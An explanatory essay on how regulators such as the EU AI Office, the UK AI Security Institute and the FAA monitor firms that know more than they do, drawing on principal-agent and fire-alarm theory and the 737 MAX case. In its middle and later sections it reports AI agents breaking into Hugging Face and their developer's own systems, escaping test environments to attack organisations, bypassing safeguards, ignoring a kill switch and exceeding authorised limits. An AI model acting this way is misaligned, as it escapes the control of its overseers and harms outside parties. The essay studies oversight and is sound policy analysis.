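# How regulators monitor private AI developers when they know less than the firms

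## Overseers, AI developers and three ways of monitoring

Regulatory monitoring is how a public agency finds out what the firms it supervises are doing. In artificial intelligence (AI), these firms are mostly frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, though each law sets its own threshold for who counts as one. These companies know far more about their models than any government does. An agency that wants to narrow the gap has three broad options: it can act when somebody else raises a problem, check the company's conduct against duties set in advance, or go and look for itself.

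The European Union's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, had to choose among these ways of monitoring in the autumn of 2026. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic had then reported that its Claude models got onto the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Both companies sent the Office incident reports, as the Act requires. Yet Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon in November that the Office still did not have full information. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report, she said that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

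The Office could wait for the next report or news story, check the companies' documents against their duties under the Act, or evaluate the models itself, which Article 92 allows when documents don't provide enough information. In early November it sent the two companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far sent only requests for information, while unnamed sources told Bloomberg that formal investigations might open in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

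### Principals, agents and what the overseer does not know

Most writing on this problem draws its theory from economics. In 1976, Michael Jensen and William Meckling defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service on the principal's behalf and gives the agent some authority to decide. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates the costs they identified: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on assurances ("bonding"), and a residual loss, which is the value lost because the agent's choices still differ from those the principal would have made. When a homeowner hires a builder, for example, she pays a surveyor to check the work, the builder pays for a guarantee, and some of the tiling is still not what she would have picked.

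The word "agent" is confusing in this field because it has two meanings. OpenAI is an agent in the economists' sense, and it also runs AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks over many steps with little human direction.

Political scientists applied the model to elected politicians and the bureaucracies that act for them. A legislature delegates without a commercial contract. It creates an agency, gives it a task and a budget, and can take both away. Governments control their regulators through laws, courts, budgets, fixed terms and transparency requirements rather than through incentives, according to Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Concluding Observations*. The difficulties are much the same as in business. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) lists unequal information, diverging preferences and a limited capacity to monitor and punish.

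The principal-agent model fits a regulator and the firm it oversees less well. The regulator does not hire the firm, pay it, or choose it from among rivals, and the firm works for its owners and customers. The AI Office, for example, cannot dismiss OpenAI and hire another developer. Calling the developer an agent therefore extends a model made for employers, and for politicians and their bureaucracies. It treats the public, acting through the regulator, as a principal with a stake in how the firm behaves. The theory's account of information still applies reasonably well, but its account of pay and contracts mostly does not, because the regulator must rely on legal duties, sanctions and whatever cooperation it can win.

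*Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives two reasons why principals can rarely, if ever, monitor agents completely. Perfect information costs too much, or it requires specialised skills that the principal lacks, which is usually why it hired the agent. A regulator also lacks these skills, although it did not choose the developer for them.

An overseer's information deficit is what it needs to know to do its job but does not. Some of the deficit comes from lack of access. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) observed that most evaluations of advanced systems, meaning tests of what a system can do or tends to do, took place inside the top companies, and that governments and other outsiders could not verify the results. Some comes from lack of expertise or staff. The rest is harder to fix because nobody, including the company, has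 the knowledge yet. Virkkunen's remark about firms that do not know what their own agents are doing describes this kind of deficit, which a power to demand documents cannot fix because the documents do not exist. The deficit is likely to be widest around internal deployment, a developer's use of a system inside the company before or without public release, where customers and outside researchers have no contact with the system.

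Goal agreement is the degree to which overseer and firm want the same outcomes. (The more common word, alignment, describes the behaviour of AI systems when used in AI.) Both can want safety, for example, but disagree considerably about how much. Developers told a committee of the British House of Commons in 2026 that they would not release unsafe models. But companies applied different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether their systems met them, according to the committee's evidence as summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

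### Reactive, rule-based and proactive monitoring

Reactive monitoring means acting on signals from others, such as incident reports, complaints, whistleblower disclosures and press reports. A food authority does this when it runs a telephone line for diners who fall ill and inspects a restaurant after the third call about it.

Rule-based monitoring means checking a firm's conduct and documents against duties written in advance. For example, when a company files its annual accounts, an official checks that they arrived on time, with the required statements and an auditor's signature. In an audit, whether of accounts or of AI, someone examines a firm's systems, practices or claims against a stated standard and reports a judgement. Duties can be precise or broad. The UK government's *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation* distinguishes precisely drafted rules from goals, and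 notes that the choice has implications for the regulator's capacity and expertise. Enforcing a duty to "mitigate serious risks", for instance, requires someone who understands the risks, while enforcing a ten-day filing deadline only requires checking the date.

Proactive monitoring means looking for problems without a prior signal, by inspection, testing or continuous observation. One example is an unannounced inspection of a restaurant kitchen that has no complaint on file. Another is the US government's practice of crashing new cars into walls with dummies inside, which El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU* compares with AI testing. A more permanent version would be an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its staff, systems and records.

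Proactive monitoring usually needs its own legal basis. Van Loo's *Regulatory Monitors*, which examines the nineteen large US federal regulators, calls this basis monitoring authority, meaning the power to collect non-public information from firms regularly and without suspicion of wrongdoing. Inspectors from the Environmental Protection Agency, for example, may enter private premises and take samples so long as the visit is part of a general and neutral plan. Slobodan Tomic, who teaches public administration at the University of York, writes that proactive monitoring rests on the belief that firms are less likely to break rules when they fear discovery and penalties. If that is right, an inspection can help deter violations even when the inspector finds none.

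No single work appears to have introduced the division into reactive, rule-based and proactive monitoring. The reactive and proactive parts come from a distinction that Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz drew in a 1984 article on how the US Congress watches the executive branch. In police-patrol oversight, the overseer regularly examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions and complain, and it acts on their complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators had good reasons to prefer fire alarms. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) cites both the original article and a 1994 reworking by Arthur Lupia and McCubbins. Rule-based monitoring comes from research on regulatory compliance, which examines whether firms obey written rules and what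 inspectors do when they don't. The three-way division combines these two literatures and applies the 1984 distinction to an agency watching firms rather than a legislature watching agencies. Van Loo also makes this shift when he compares inspectors with police officers on patrol.

In practice the categories overlap. A duty to report incidents is a written rule, so an official who checks whether a company reported on time is doing rule-based monitoring, while a colleague who then acts on the report is monitoring reactively. Patrols also depend on earlier information. *Smart Enforcement* (Blanc and Faure, 2018) discusses the claim that inspectors should choose their targets by risk rather than at random, and an agency's idea of where the risk lies will come partly from old complaints and filings. Alarms have also led governments to create or expand patrols. Van Loo traces federal inspection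 of American meatpacking to the outcry over Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* in 1906, and the later doubling of offshore energy inspectors to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010.

### Who oversees frontier developers in December 2026

Legal power over frontier developers and the technical skill to examine their models do not reliably sit in the same institution.

The EU's AI Office has the widest formal powers. It is part of the European Commission, which established it by a decision of 24 January 2024 (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024, *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*). It could enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, and three weeks later it sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can demand technical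 documentation, investigate, and fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales.

It is disputed how far those powers extend to testing. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests under real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists therefore doubt that the Act covers the summer's break-ins. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* carried a different view from a Commission official, who said that the Office will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On this reading, the Office gains its powers over a failed test only after the failure has affected someone outside the firm. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, also reported criticism within Europe of how fast the Commission was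 enforcing the Act and with what resources.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has technical skill but no regulatory power. It describes itself as a research organisation within government, with more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before their release. Its founding paper stated that it was not a regulator and would not be responsible for release decisions. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory access to models as one of ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee wants a regulator with legal powers, separate from AISI.

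On 19 October the British government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, reads it in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and impose sanctions on those that refuse. Those powers would belong to the government and would not by themselves make AISI a regulator. The government also promised AISI a further £120 million that month (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Around the start of December the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking rather than requiring companies to be transparent and to work with the institute (10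 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

The US federal body has little money and no power to compel firms. Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions an executive order, consistent with the new name, that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, El Comercio reported in November from an Associated Press story. Staff had also recently been asked to report informally to a White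 House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and critics fear that officials could soften or bury the center's findings.

Developers choose whether to give the federal government access to their models before release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to draw up a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 10 November, would make reviews compulsory and require developers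 to open their models to the National Security Agency rather than to CAISSI.

Binding duties written specifically for frontier developers come from American states. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, the Attorney General can seek civil penalties and the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, but the law gives neither the right to test a model. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, places an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and leaves penalties to the Attorney General. Illinois has added its own statute. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that several states had already begun investigations by November.

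## What public-administration theory predicts

The standard principal-agent model assumes that the two sides want different things, so it poorly describes a regulator and a developer that both want safe systems. In *Principal-Agent Models: An Expansion?* (1998), Richard Waterman and Kenneth Meier questioned that assumption and the assumption that the agent always knows more than the principal. They argued that goals and information vary between relationships and can change over time.

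### Waterman and Meier's eight relationships

Waterman and Meier sorted relationships between politicians and bureaucrats by whether their goals conflict, whether the principal has much information, and whether the agent does. This gives eight types:

| Who has much information | Goals conflict | Goals agree |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Advocacy coalitions | Policy subsystems |
| Only the agent | Principal-agent | Plato's Republic |
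| Only the principal | Patronage systems | Bottom line |
| Neither | Bumper sticker politics | Theocracy |

The standard principal-agent model covers only the case where the two sides' goals conflict and only the agent is informed. When their goals conflict and both are informed, they fight as rival coalitions, each with its own experts. When neither knows much, they argue in slogans.

A regulator that shares a developer's goals but cannot judge its work belongs in the cell called Plato's Republic, after the dialogue in which rulers know what is good for the city and the citizens they govern do not. Similarly, a patient can't assess her surgeon's work, but her ignorance does her little harm because they both want the operation to succeed. The agent could use its extra knowledge to deceive the principal, but it has no motive to do so when they share the same goals. Monitoring and penalties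 therefore have much less to correct than they do in the standard model.

Agreement on goals does not protect the principal from honest mistakes. A developer that sincerely wants a safe model can still overlook a dangerous behaviour. The table also has only two classes of goals, so it has no place for partial agreement.

The principal may also not know which cell it is in. If it knows little about what the agent does, it probably knows little about what the agent wants, and much of what it believes about the agent's goals will come from the agent. A sincere company and one that only claims to be sincere could give a regulator identical assurances. The regulator therefore acts on its belief about how far the company shares its goals, and that belief may be wrong.

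### Why legislators prefer fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz argued in a 1984 article that Congress was overseeing executive agencies all the time, and that scholars who thought it neglected this duty had overlooked its method. Magazinnik, in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology course *Introduction to the American Political Process*, lists the argument's three assumptions: Congress can choose between police patrols and fire alarms, its members want credit and re-election, and executive agencies act as its agents.

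Under these assumptions, members of Congress have several reasons to prefer alarms. A patrol takes up their time, because they must read documents, commission studies and hold hearings, and much of this effort goes to decisions that no voter objects to. Because a patrol examines only a sample, it also misses some decisions that voters do object to. Under a fire-alarm system, citizens and interest groups do most of the looking, and members can earn constituents' gratitude by responding to their complaints. Responses to alarms also make headlines, whereas routine oversight, as the political scientist Morris Fiorina observed in the 1980s, takes time and effort and brings members little electoral reward (cited in Brookings 2016).

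McCubbins and Schwartz also gave a reason unrelated to elections. Legislators often write vague goals into statutes, so an official who examines a sample of decisions may be unable to tell which ones violate the law's purpose. Complaints help to settle what that purpose was. If a law tells an agency to protect consumers "adequately", legislators may work out what they meant by that only when consumers complain.

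These reasons apply only partly to a regulator that watches firms. Its staff do not stand for election, so they gain less from solving a voter's problem. But their budgets are limited, and they benefit as much as legislators do when somebody else pays for the search. They also have reason to worry about blame, because after a disaster a legislature will probably ask why the regulator ignored a complaint, and it is less likely to praise an inspection that found nothing. The argument from vague goals applies with some force to the broad duties in AI law.

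McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that the bureaucracy was quite accountable to Congress. Magazinnik contrasts this with Rachel Potter's argument that agencies often move first and write rules in ways that favour themselves, rather than simply submitting to the procedures their principals create. A regulated firm can do something similar if it decides what to record and how to describe a product before any outsider can complain about it.

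### When an overseer can learn from an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the overseer has reason to believe it. Political scientists had long disagreed over whether legislators could control experts. As Lupia and McCubbins explained in *Learning from Oversight* (1994), some assumed that bureaucrats would use their expertise to mislead legislators, so delegating a task meant abdicating responsibility for it. Others assumed that oversight would solve the problem. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (1994), a companion article by Lupia and McCubbins, asked when a poorly informed legislator can learn enough to tell good decisions from bad ones.

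In delegation theory, a legislator has three sources of information about an agency. She can monitor it directly, which is expensive and undoes some of the saving that made delegation attractive. She can ask the agency, which has the information but may not want to share it. Or she can ask an informed third party, which may have its own interests. Most regulators mix these sources. *Bureaucracy*, the opening chapter of a book on American environmental officials, describes the Clean Water Act's permit programme, which covered some 60,000 permits to discharge waste into rivers and other surface waters. Permit holders had to report their discharges regularly, and officials screened the reports for violations. Inspectors were also supposed to visit every year, but staff at the Environmental Protection Agency said they had too few people to study every state's environmental programme comprehensively.

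Lupia and McCubbins then built a formal model of an overseer who listens to an alarm. An agency has proposed a new policy, and the overseer must accept it or keep the existing one. Policies lie on a line from 0 to 1, and each player prefers whichever policy is closer to its own ideal point. The overseer does not know where the proposal lies, but the alarm-raiser does and tells the overseer, truthfully or not, whether the proposal is better for the overseer than the existing policy. With probability *v*, a verifier then reveals the truth, and an alarm-raiser caught lying incurs a penalty *t*. The overseer can then spend resources to investigate for itself before deciding.

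Four conditions let the overseer learn from the message. They can partly substitute for one another, but if all four are missing, the overseer learns nothing.

- **There is a penalty for lying.** What matters is the expected penalty, *t* × *v*. The overseer still cannot be sure that the message is true, but it can rule out cases in which a lie would have gained the alarm-raiser less than it cost.
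- **Someone informed has taken a costly action.** An engineer who gives up a well-paid job to report a fault is more believable than one who posts an anonymous comment. In the model, the agency itself pays to make a proposal, so the overseer can infer that the proposal changes policy by enough to justify the expense.
- **The alarm-raiser and the overseer want similar things.** People who want the same outcome have little reason to mislead each other. If the overseer is certain that the alarm-raiser wants the opposite outcome, it can ignore the message.
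- **Somebody may verify the message.** Verification helps directly, by giving the overseer the truth, and indirectly, because an alarm-raiser who expects a check has less to gain from lying.

Suppose a company makes a false complaint to a regulator about a rival's product and would gain £10 million if the regulator blocked it. The regulator has a one-in-five chance of discovering the lie, in which case the complaint fails and the company pays a £40 million fine. The company's expected gain from lying is 0.8 × £10 million, or £8 million, and its expected fine is 0.2 × £40 million, also £8 million. It therefore has no financial reason to lie unless it would gain more than £10 million. If the chance of discovery rises to one in two, that threshold rises to £40 million. A regulator can make complaints much more reliable by checking more of them, without increasing the fine.

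Lupia and McCubbins suggested that legislators create verifiers by encouraging competition among adversaries who would gladly expose each other's lies. This should work best on issues that matter to many well-informed groups. Legislators can also choose informants who share their goals, but relying on this alone is risky because informants they trust can mislead them.

In the model, if direct monitoring takes too many resources and the alarms are uninformative, delegation amounts to abdication, and the result depends entirely on whether the agent happens to share the principal's goals. Plato's Republic is the fortunate case, in which the principal has lost control but still gets roughly what it wanted.

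The model assumes that whoever raises the alarm knows the truth, so every message is either honest or a lie. This limits how far it applies to regulators of new technology, because an honest informant can also be wrong. A developer whose tests missed a dangerous capability will sincerely report that the capability is absent, and penalties for lying do nothing to prevent that mistake.

The alarm-raiser in the model also always speaks up. In practice, people who know about a problem may stay silent because they fear for their jobs, have signed confidentiality agreements or own shares in the company. Victims may not know that a particular system harmed them. Others speak up too readily, such as a competitor that wants a rival delayed. An overseer can discount a biased complaint if it understands the complainant's motives, but silence is harder to interpret, because a quiet year could mean that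 nothing went wrong or that problems went unreported.

### Why agreement and ignorance lead an agency to wait

These theories can be combined into a prediction about an agency that believes a firm shares its goals and knows much less than the firm does. Assume that the agency has limited staff and searches only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that there is a problem the firm will not fix unprompted, *d* the chance that a search would find and recognise the problem, *L* the harm that finding it would prevent, and *c* the cost of searching. The agency searches if:

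*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Goal agreement lowers *p*. If the agency thinks the company wants safe products as much as it does, it will expect the company to look for faults and correct them, so a public search seems to duplicate work the company is already doing.

The information deficit lowers *d*, because an inspector who does not understand a system may look in the wrong place or mistake a fault for normal behaviour. The deficit also tends to raise *c*, because the agency must first hire specialists or train its staff. With a lower *p*, a lower *d* and a higher *c*, more searches fail the test.

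An alarm, such as a credible report that a product has injured someone, raises *p* sharply. It also shows the agency where to look, which raises *d*, and narrows the search, which lowers *c*. So the agency comes to rely mainly on reactive monitoring, in which it waits for an alarm, investigates the reported problem, and resumes waiting once it has dealt with the problem.

Rule-based monitoring should come second, because filings are easy to check, but writing a useful rule requires more technical knowledge. An agency that lacks that knowledge can write broad duties and let the company interpret them, or adopt the industry's own standards. Either way, its officials may spend their time checking documents whose content they cannot assess.

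The inequality behind this prediction leaves out some benefits of searching. An agency learns from each search, which raises *d* the next time, so one that plans several years ahead might search even when it expects to find nothing. If inspections deter violations, searching also lowers *p*. *L* may also be large enough to justify a search even when *p* and *d* are both small. If a single failure could kill thousands of people, an alarm that sounds after the failure is not much use.

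The prediction therefore describes what agencies will tend to do and does not justify waiting. It applies best to an agency that plans from year to year, faces moderate harms and can rely on others to complain.

### Rival predictions

Other theories reach different conclusions from the same situation. *Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management* (1997), by James Davis, David Schoorman and Lex Donaldson, sets out stewardship theory, which holds that some managers identify with their organisation's purpose and get more satisfaction from serving it than from serving themselves. Close supervision can discourage such people, so the principal does better to trust them, give them discretion and work with them.

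Stewardship theory predicts that a regulator will cooperate actively with the firm, meeting it often, sharing information and solving problems jointly without waiting for a complaint. David Van Slyke (2007), in *Agents or Stewards*, tested principal-agent theory and stewardship theory on government contracts with non-profit social services in New York State. He found that relationships generally moved towards stewardship as the parties came to know each other, although governments kept monitoring the non-profits as well as trusting them. This is fairly weak evidence about technology companies, which have shareholders and much more money at stake than these non-profits.

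Research on how agencies acquire information suggests that a poorly informed agency will try to learn. Sean Gailmard and John Patty modeled when officials choose to develop expertise. In their model, civil servants could earn more in the private sector, so governments cannot attract expertise with pay alone. Officials will work to become experts only if they can later use their knowledge to influence policy, and job security makes them more willing to do that work.

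The theory predicts that an agency whose staff have discretion and job security will respond to an information deficit by hiring, studying and running trial inspections. An agency without them will stay uninformed and have high turnover, which Gailmard and Patty call a regime of clerkship. In their model, only officials who care strongly about policy, whom they call zealots, bother to become experts. The principal therefore can't have expertise without strong opinions, and it will support the development of expertise only if those opinions are not too far from its own.

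The economist Claude Ménard studies hybrids, arrangements between a market and a single organisation, such as franchises and joint ventures, in which the parties remain legally separate but share some decisions. In *The Economics of Hybrid Organizations* (2004), he argued that hybrids need stronger central coordination as uncertainty and the parties' dependence on one another grow. Applied to auditing, his argument implies that private auditors can do most of the work when results are easy to verify, and that public bodies should become more involved when uncertainty and verification costs are high. Merlin Stein and colleagues (2024) compared auditing in nine regulated industries and made a similar recommendation for the most safety-critical AI audits.

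Hybrid theory thus treats high verification costs as a reason for the state to do more of the searching itself, whereas in the inequality above they make the agency less likely to search. The predictions differ partly because hybrid theory mainly describes which arrangements are efficient. An agency may fail to adopt an efficient arrangement because it has no money for it or because nobody inside the agency would benefit from the change.

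Researchers can tell these predictions apart by observing how an agency uses spare money and staff when it has the legal power to search and nobody has raised an alarm. The waiting theory predicts that the agency will use them to handle reports or to oversee another industry. Stewardship theory predicts more joint work with the firm and fewer independent checks. An agency that invests in learning will hire specialists and start examining products before anything has gone wrong. Under hybrid governance, public staff will take over the assessments that are hardest to verify.

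An agency's behavior after a fatal accident is less informative, because all these theories are compatible with an investigation at that point. Observing an agency that lacks the power or money to search doesn't help much either, because it would wait regardless of what it believed about the firm.

### The FAA, Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation is a useful test because the regulator had legal powers and long experience, and the firm had an obvious interest in safe products. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. For decades it has delegated part of this work to the manufacturers' own employees. Under the older system, the FAA appointed these people individually. In 2009 it authorised Boeing to run its own certification unit under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, which let the company select the staff.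 The unit grew to about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had a few dozen.

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in January 2012 and received approval in March 2017. The aircraft had a new flight-control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down automatically. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor had triggered MCAS. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after regulators in China and Europe had acted.

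The FAA delegated more of the work to Boeing as certification went on, according to a 2020 timeline by the Department of Transportation's inspector general. It had at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. During flight testing that year, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could also operate at low speed and move the tail's horizontal stabiliser much further. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not. The agency did its own detailed analysis of MCAS only after the Lion Air crash.

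The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, had reached a similar judgement in October 2019. It found that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS, and was not involved enough, to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. Information about the system was scattered across several documents, so even a diligent reader would have struggled to piece it together.

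This sequence fits the waiting prediction fairly well. The FAA assumed that Boeing wanted a safe aircraft, left much of the search for problems to Boeing's staff, and looked closely at MCAS only after a crash drew attention to it. Even then, the FAA sent pilots new instructions and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December 2018 the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

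Earlier warnings were muted or went unheeded. In 2015 the inspector general warned that the FAA lacked an effective staffing model and a risk-based process for overseeing such units. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, published by the House committee, 39% of responding certification staff perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These employees were the best placed to raise an alarm, but many of them had reasons to keep quiet. The FAA could not rely on Boeing's own account either. In a January 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides on pilot training. A jury later acquitted the one pilot prosecutors charged.

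In other respects the case departs from the prediction. The FAA employed experienced engineers and had certified 737s since the 1960s, so both sides were reasonably well informed at the start, unlike in Plato's Republic. Delegation then widened the information deficit, because the FAA's engineers saw less of the work. Some of the FAA's ignorance was therefore a result of waiting, whereas the prediction treats ignorance as the cause.

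Boeing's goals also diverged from the FAA's while the FAA continued to trust the company. Boeing was competing with the Airbus A320neo and wanted to keep down the cost of pilot training, which gave it a reason to play down a new system. The House committee listed this commercial pressure among the main causes of the failure. A regulator that had assessed Boeing's goals only when the programme began would have missed the change.

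Congress had pressed the FAA for years to delegate more, and did so again in a law passed in October 2018, three weeks before the Lion Air crash. The FAA may have held back partly because Congress told it to and gave it too few staff to do otherwise. If so, the case is weaker evidence for the theory, which attributes waiting to the agency's own assessment of what a search would achieve.

Stewardship theory explains the trust between the FAA and Boeing at least as well as the waiting prediction does. It explains the handling of information less well, because stewards should share what they know, and news of the 2016 change did not reach the engineers who needed it. Before the crashes, FAA officials took a smaller part in checking the design as it became more complicated, which is the opposite of what hybrid governance would recommend. There is also little sign that the agency was building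 up its own knowledge of MCAS before October 2018, although the work on information acquisition suggests that it would have been.

A special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its process in certifying the 737 MAX and that delegation remained an appropriate and effective system. American airline safety had improved over a long period while certification was delegated, and the 737 MAX is famous because it went wrong. One disaster can show how waiting fails, but a fair estimate of how often it fails would have to include the many delegated approvals that caused no trouble.

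In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required the FAA to approve individual members of manufacturers' certification units and extended protection to whistleblowers in manufacturing companies. In Lupia and McCubbins's terms, the law improved the screening of informants and made it less risky for them to speak. It did less to change how the FAA watched Boeing's factories. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, and investigators found that workers had not refitted four bolts meant to hold it in place. The FAA's administrator, Michael Whitaker, told senators that June that his agency had been too hands-off, relying too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections. By then the agency had put more inspectors in Boeing's factories.

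## Judging a developer's goals and the agency's missing information

The FAA kept trusting Boeing after the company's goals had shifted, while the FAA's own engineers knew less and less about the aircraft. Before choosing how to monitor an AI developer, an agency likewise has to judge how closely the developer's goals match its own and what information the agency needs but lacks. It uses both judgements to estimate whether a search would be worthwhile.

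### What developers say and what they give up

Frontier developers generally say they want safe systems, so an agency learns little about any one of them from that statement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that the company's "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

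A company's actions are better evidence of its goals if they require a sacrifice that a company with other goals would have been less willing to make. Lupia and McCubbins made this point about informants, and it applies equally well to developers.

OpenAI gave up training time at least twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) of its latest models, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In late September it paused most work in which its most capable models use tools, the Associated Press reported. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* linked a pause to an agent that had bypassed several safeguards and failed to respond to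 a "kill switch". That month OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what OpenAI had authorised it to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

The shelved release is the strongest of these signals. OpenAI gave up a product launch because of its own test results, at a time when its rivals were releasing new models every few weeks.

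The training pauses are harder to interpret because they followed the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI had other reasons to stop. California alleges that OpenAI's agents had also broken into the company's own infrastructure and obtained administrator access to critical systems, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If so, OpenAI needed to regain control for its own sake. This still counts as goal agreement, but the company's reasons affect how long it will last. A company that paused to protect itself may resume once its own systems are secure, even if some risk to people outside the company remains.

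Statements about slowing down are weaker evidence. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers allow embedded evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, did not, and argued that if experiments were unsafe then "we have to shut the labs down", as Tom's Hardware reported.

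A company that endorses a coordinated slowdown gives up little until its rivals agree to slow down too. A developer that sincerely feared a race would endorse it, but so would one that had fallen behind and wanted the leader to wait. Admitting embedded evaluators is a better test of a company's goals, because it can do that without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic committed to admitting them, and Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

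On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported complaints from AI safety researchers that the terms fell far short of Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements because nobody was forcing OpenAI to sign them, but judged that they did not meet the promise. An agency could fairly conclude that OpenAI had done part of what it promised.

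### Competition and Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge from its scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

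Anthropic may have put its market position ahead of caution. Or it may still have wanted safety but thought that pausing alone would achieve nothing, because a less careful rival would take the lead. Amodei's later call for a coordinated slowdown fits the second explanation, although a company protecting its market position could also make that call to hide its motive. Under either explanation, a regulator should not expect Anthropic to stop on its own in a close race.

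Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe how competition works against safety inside a company. A developer that is first to automate its own research can use the gains to move faster still, so it loses more than a month's sales with each month of delay. Protecting a powerful internal model might require computers with no internet connection, tight limits on who can use the model, and monitoring of employees who could steal it. These measures take money and slow the work, so a company that skips them may automate its research first.

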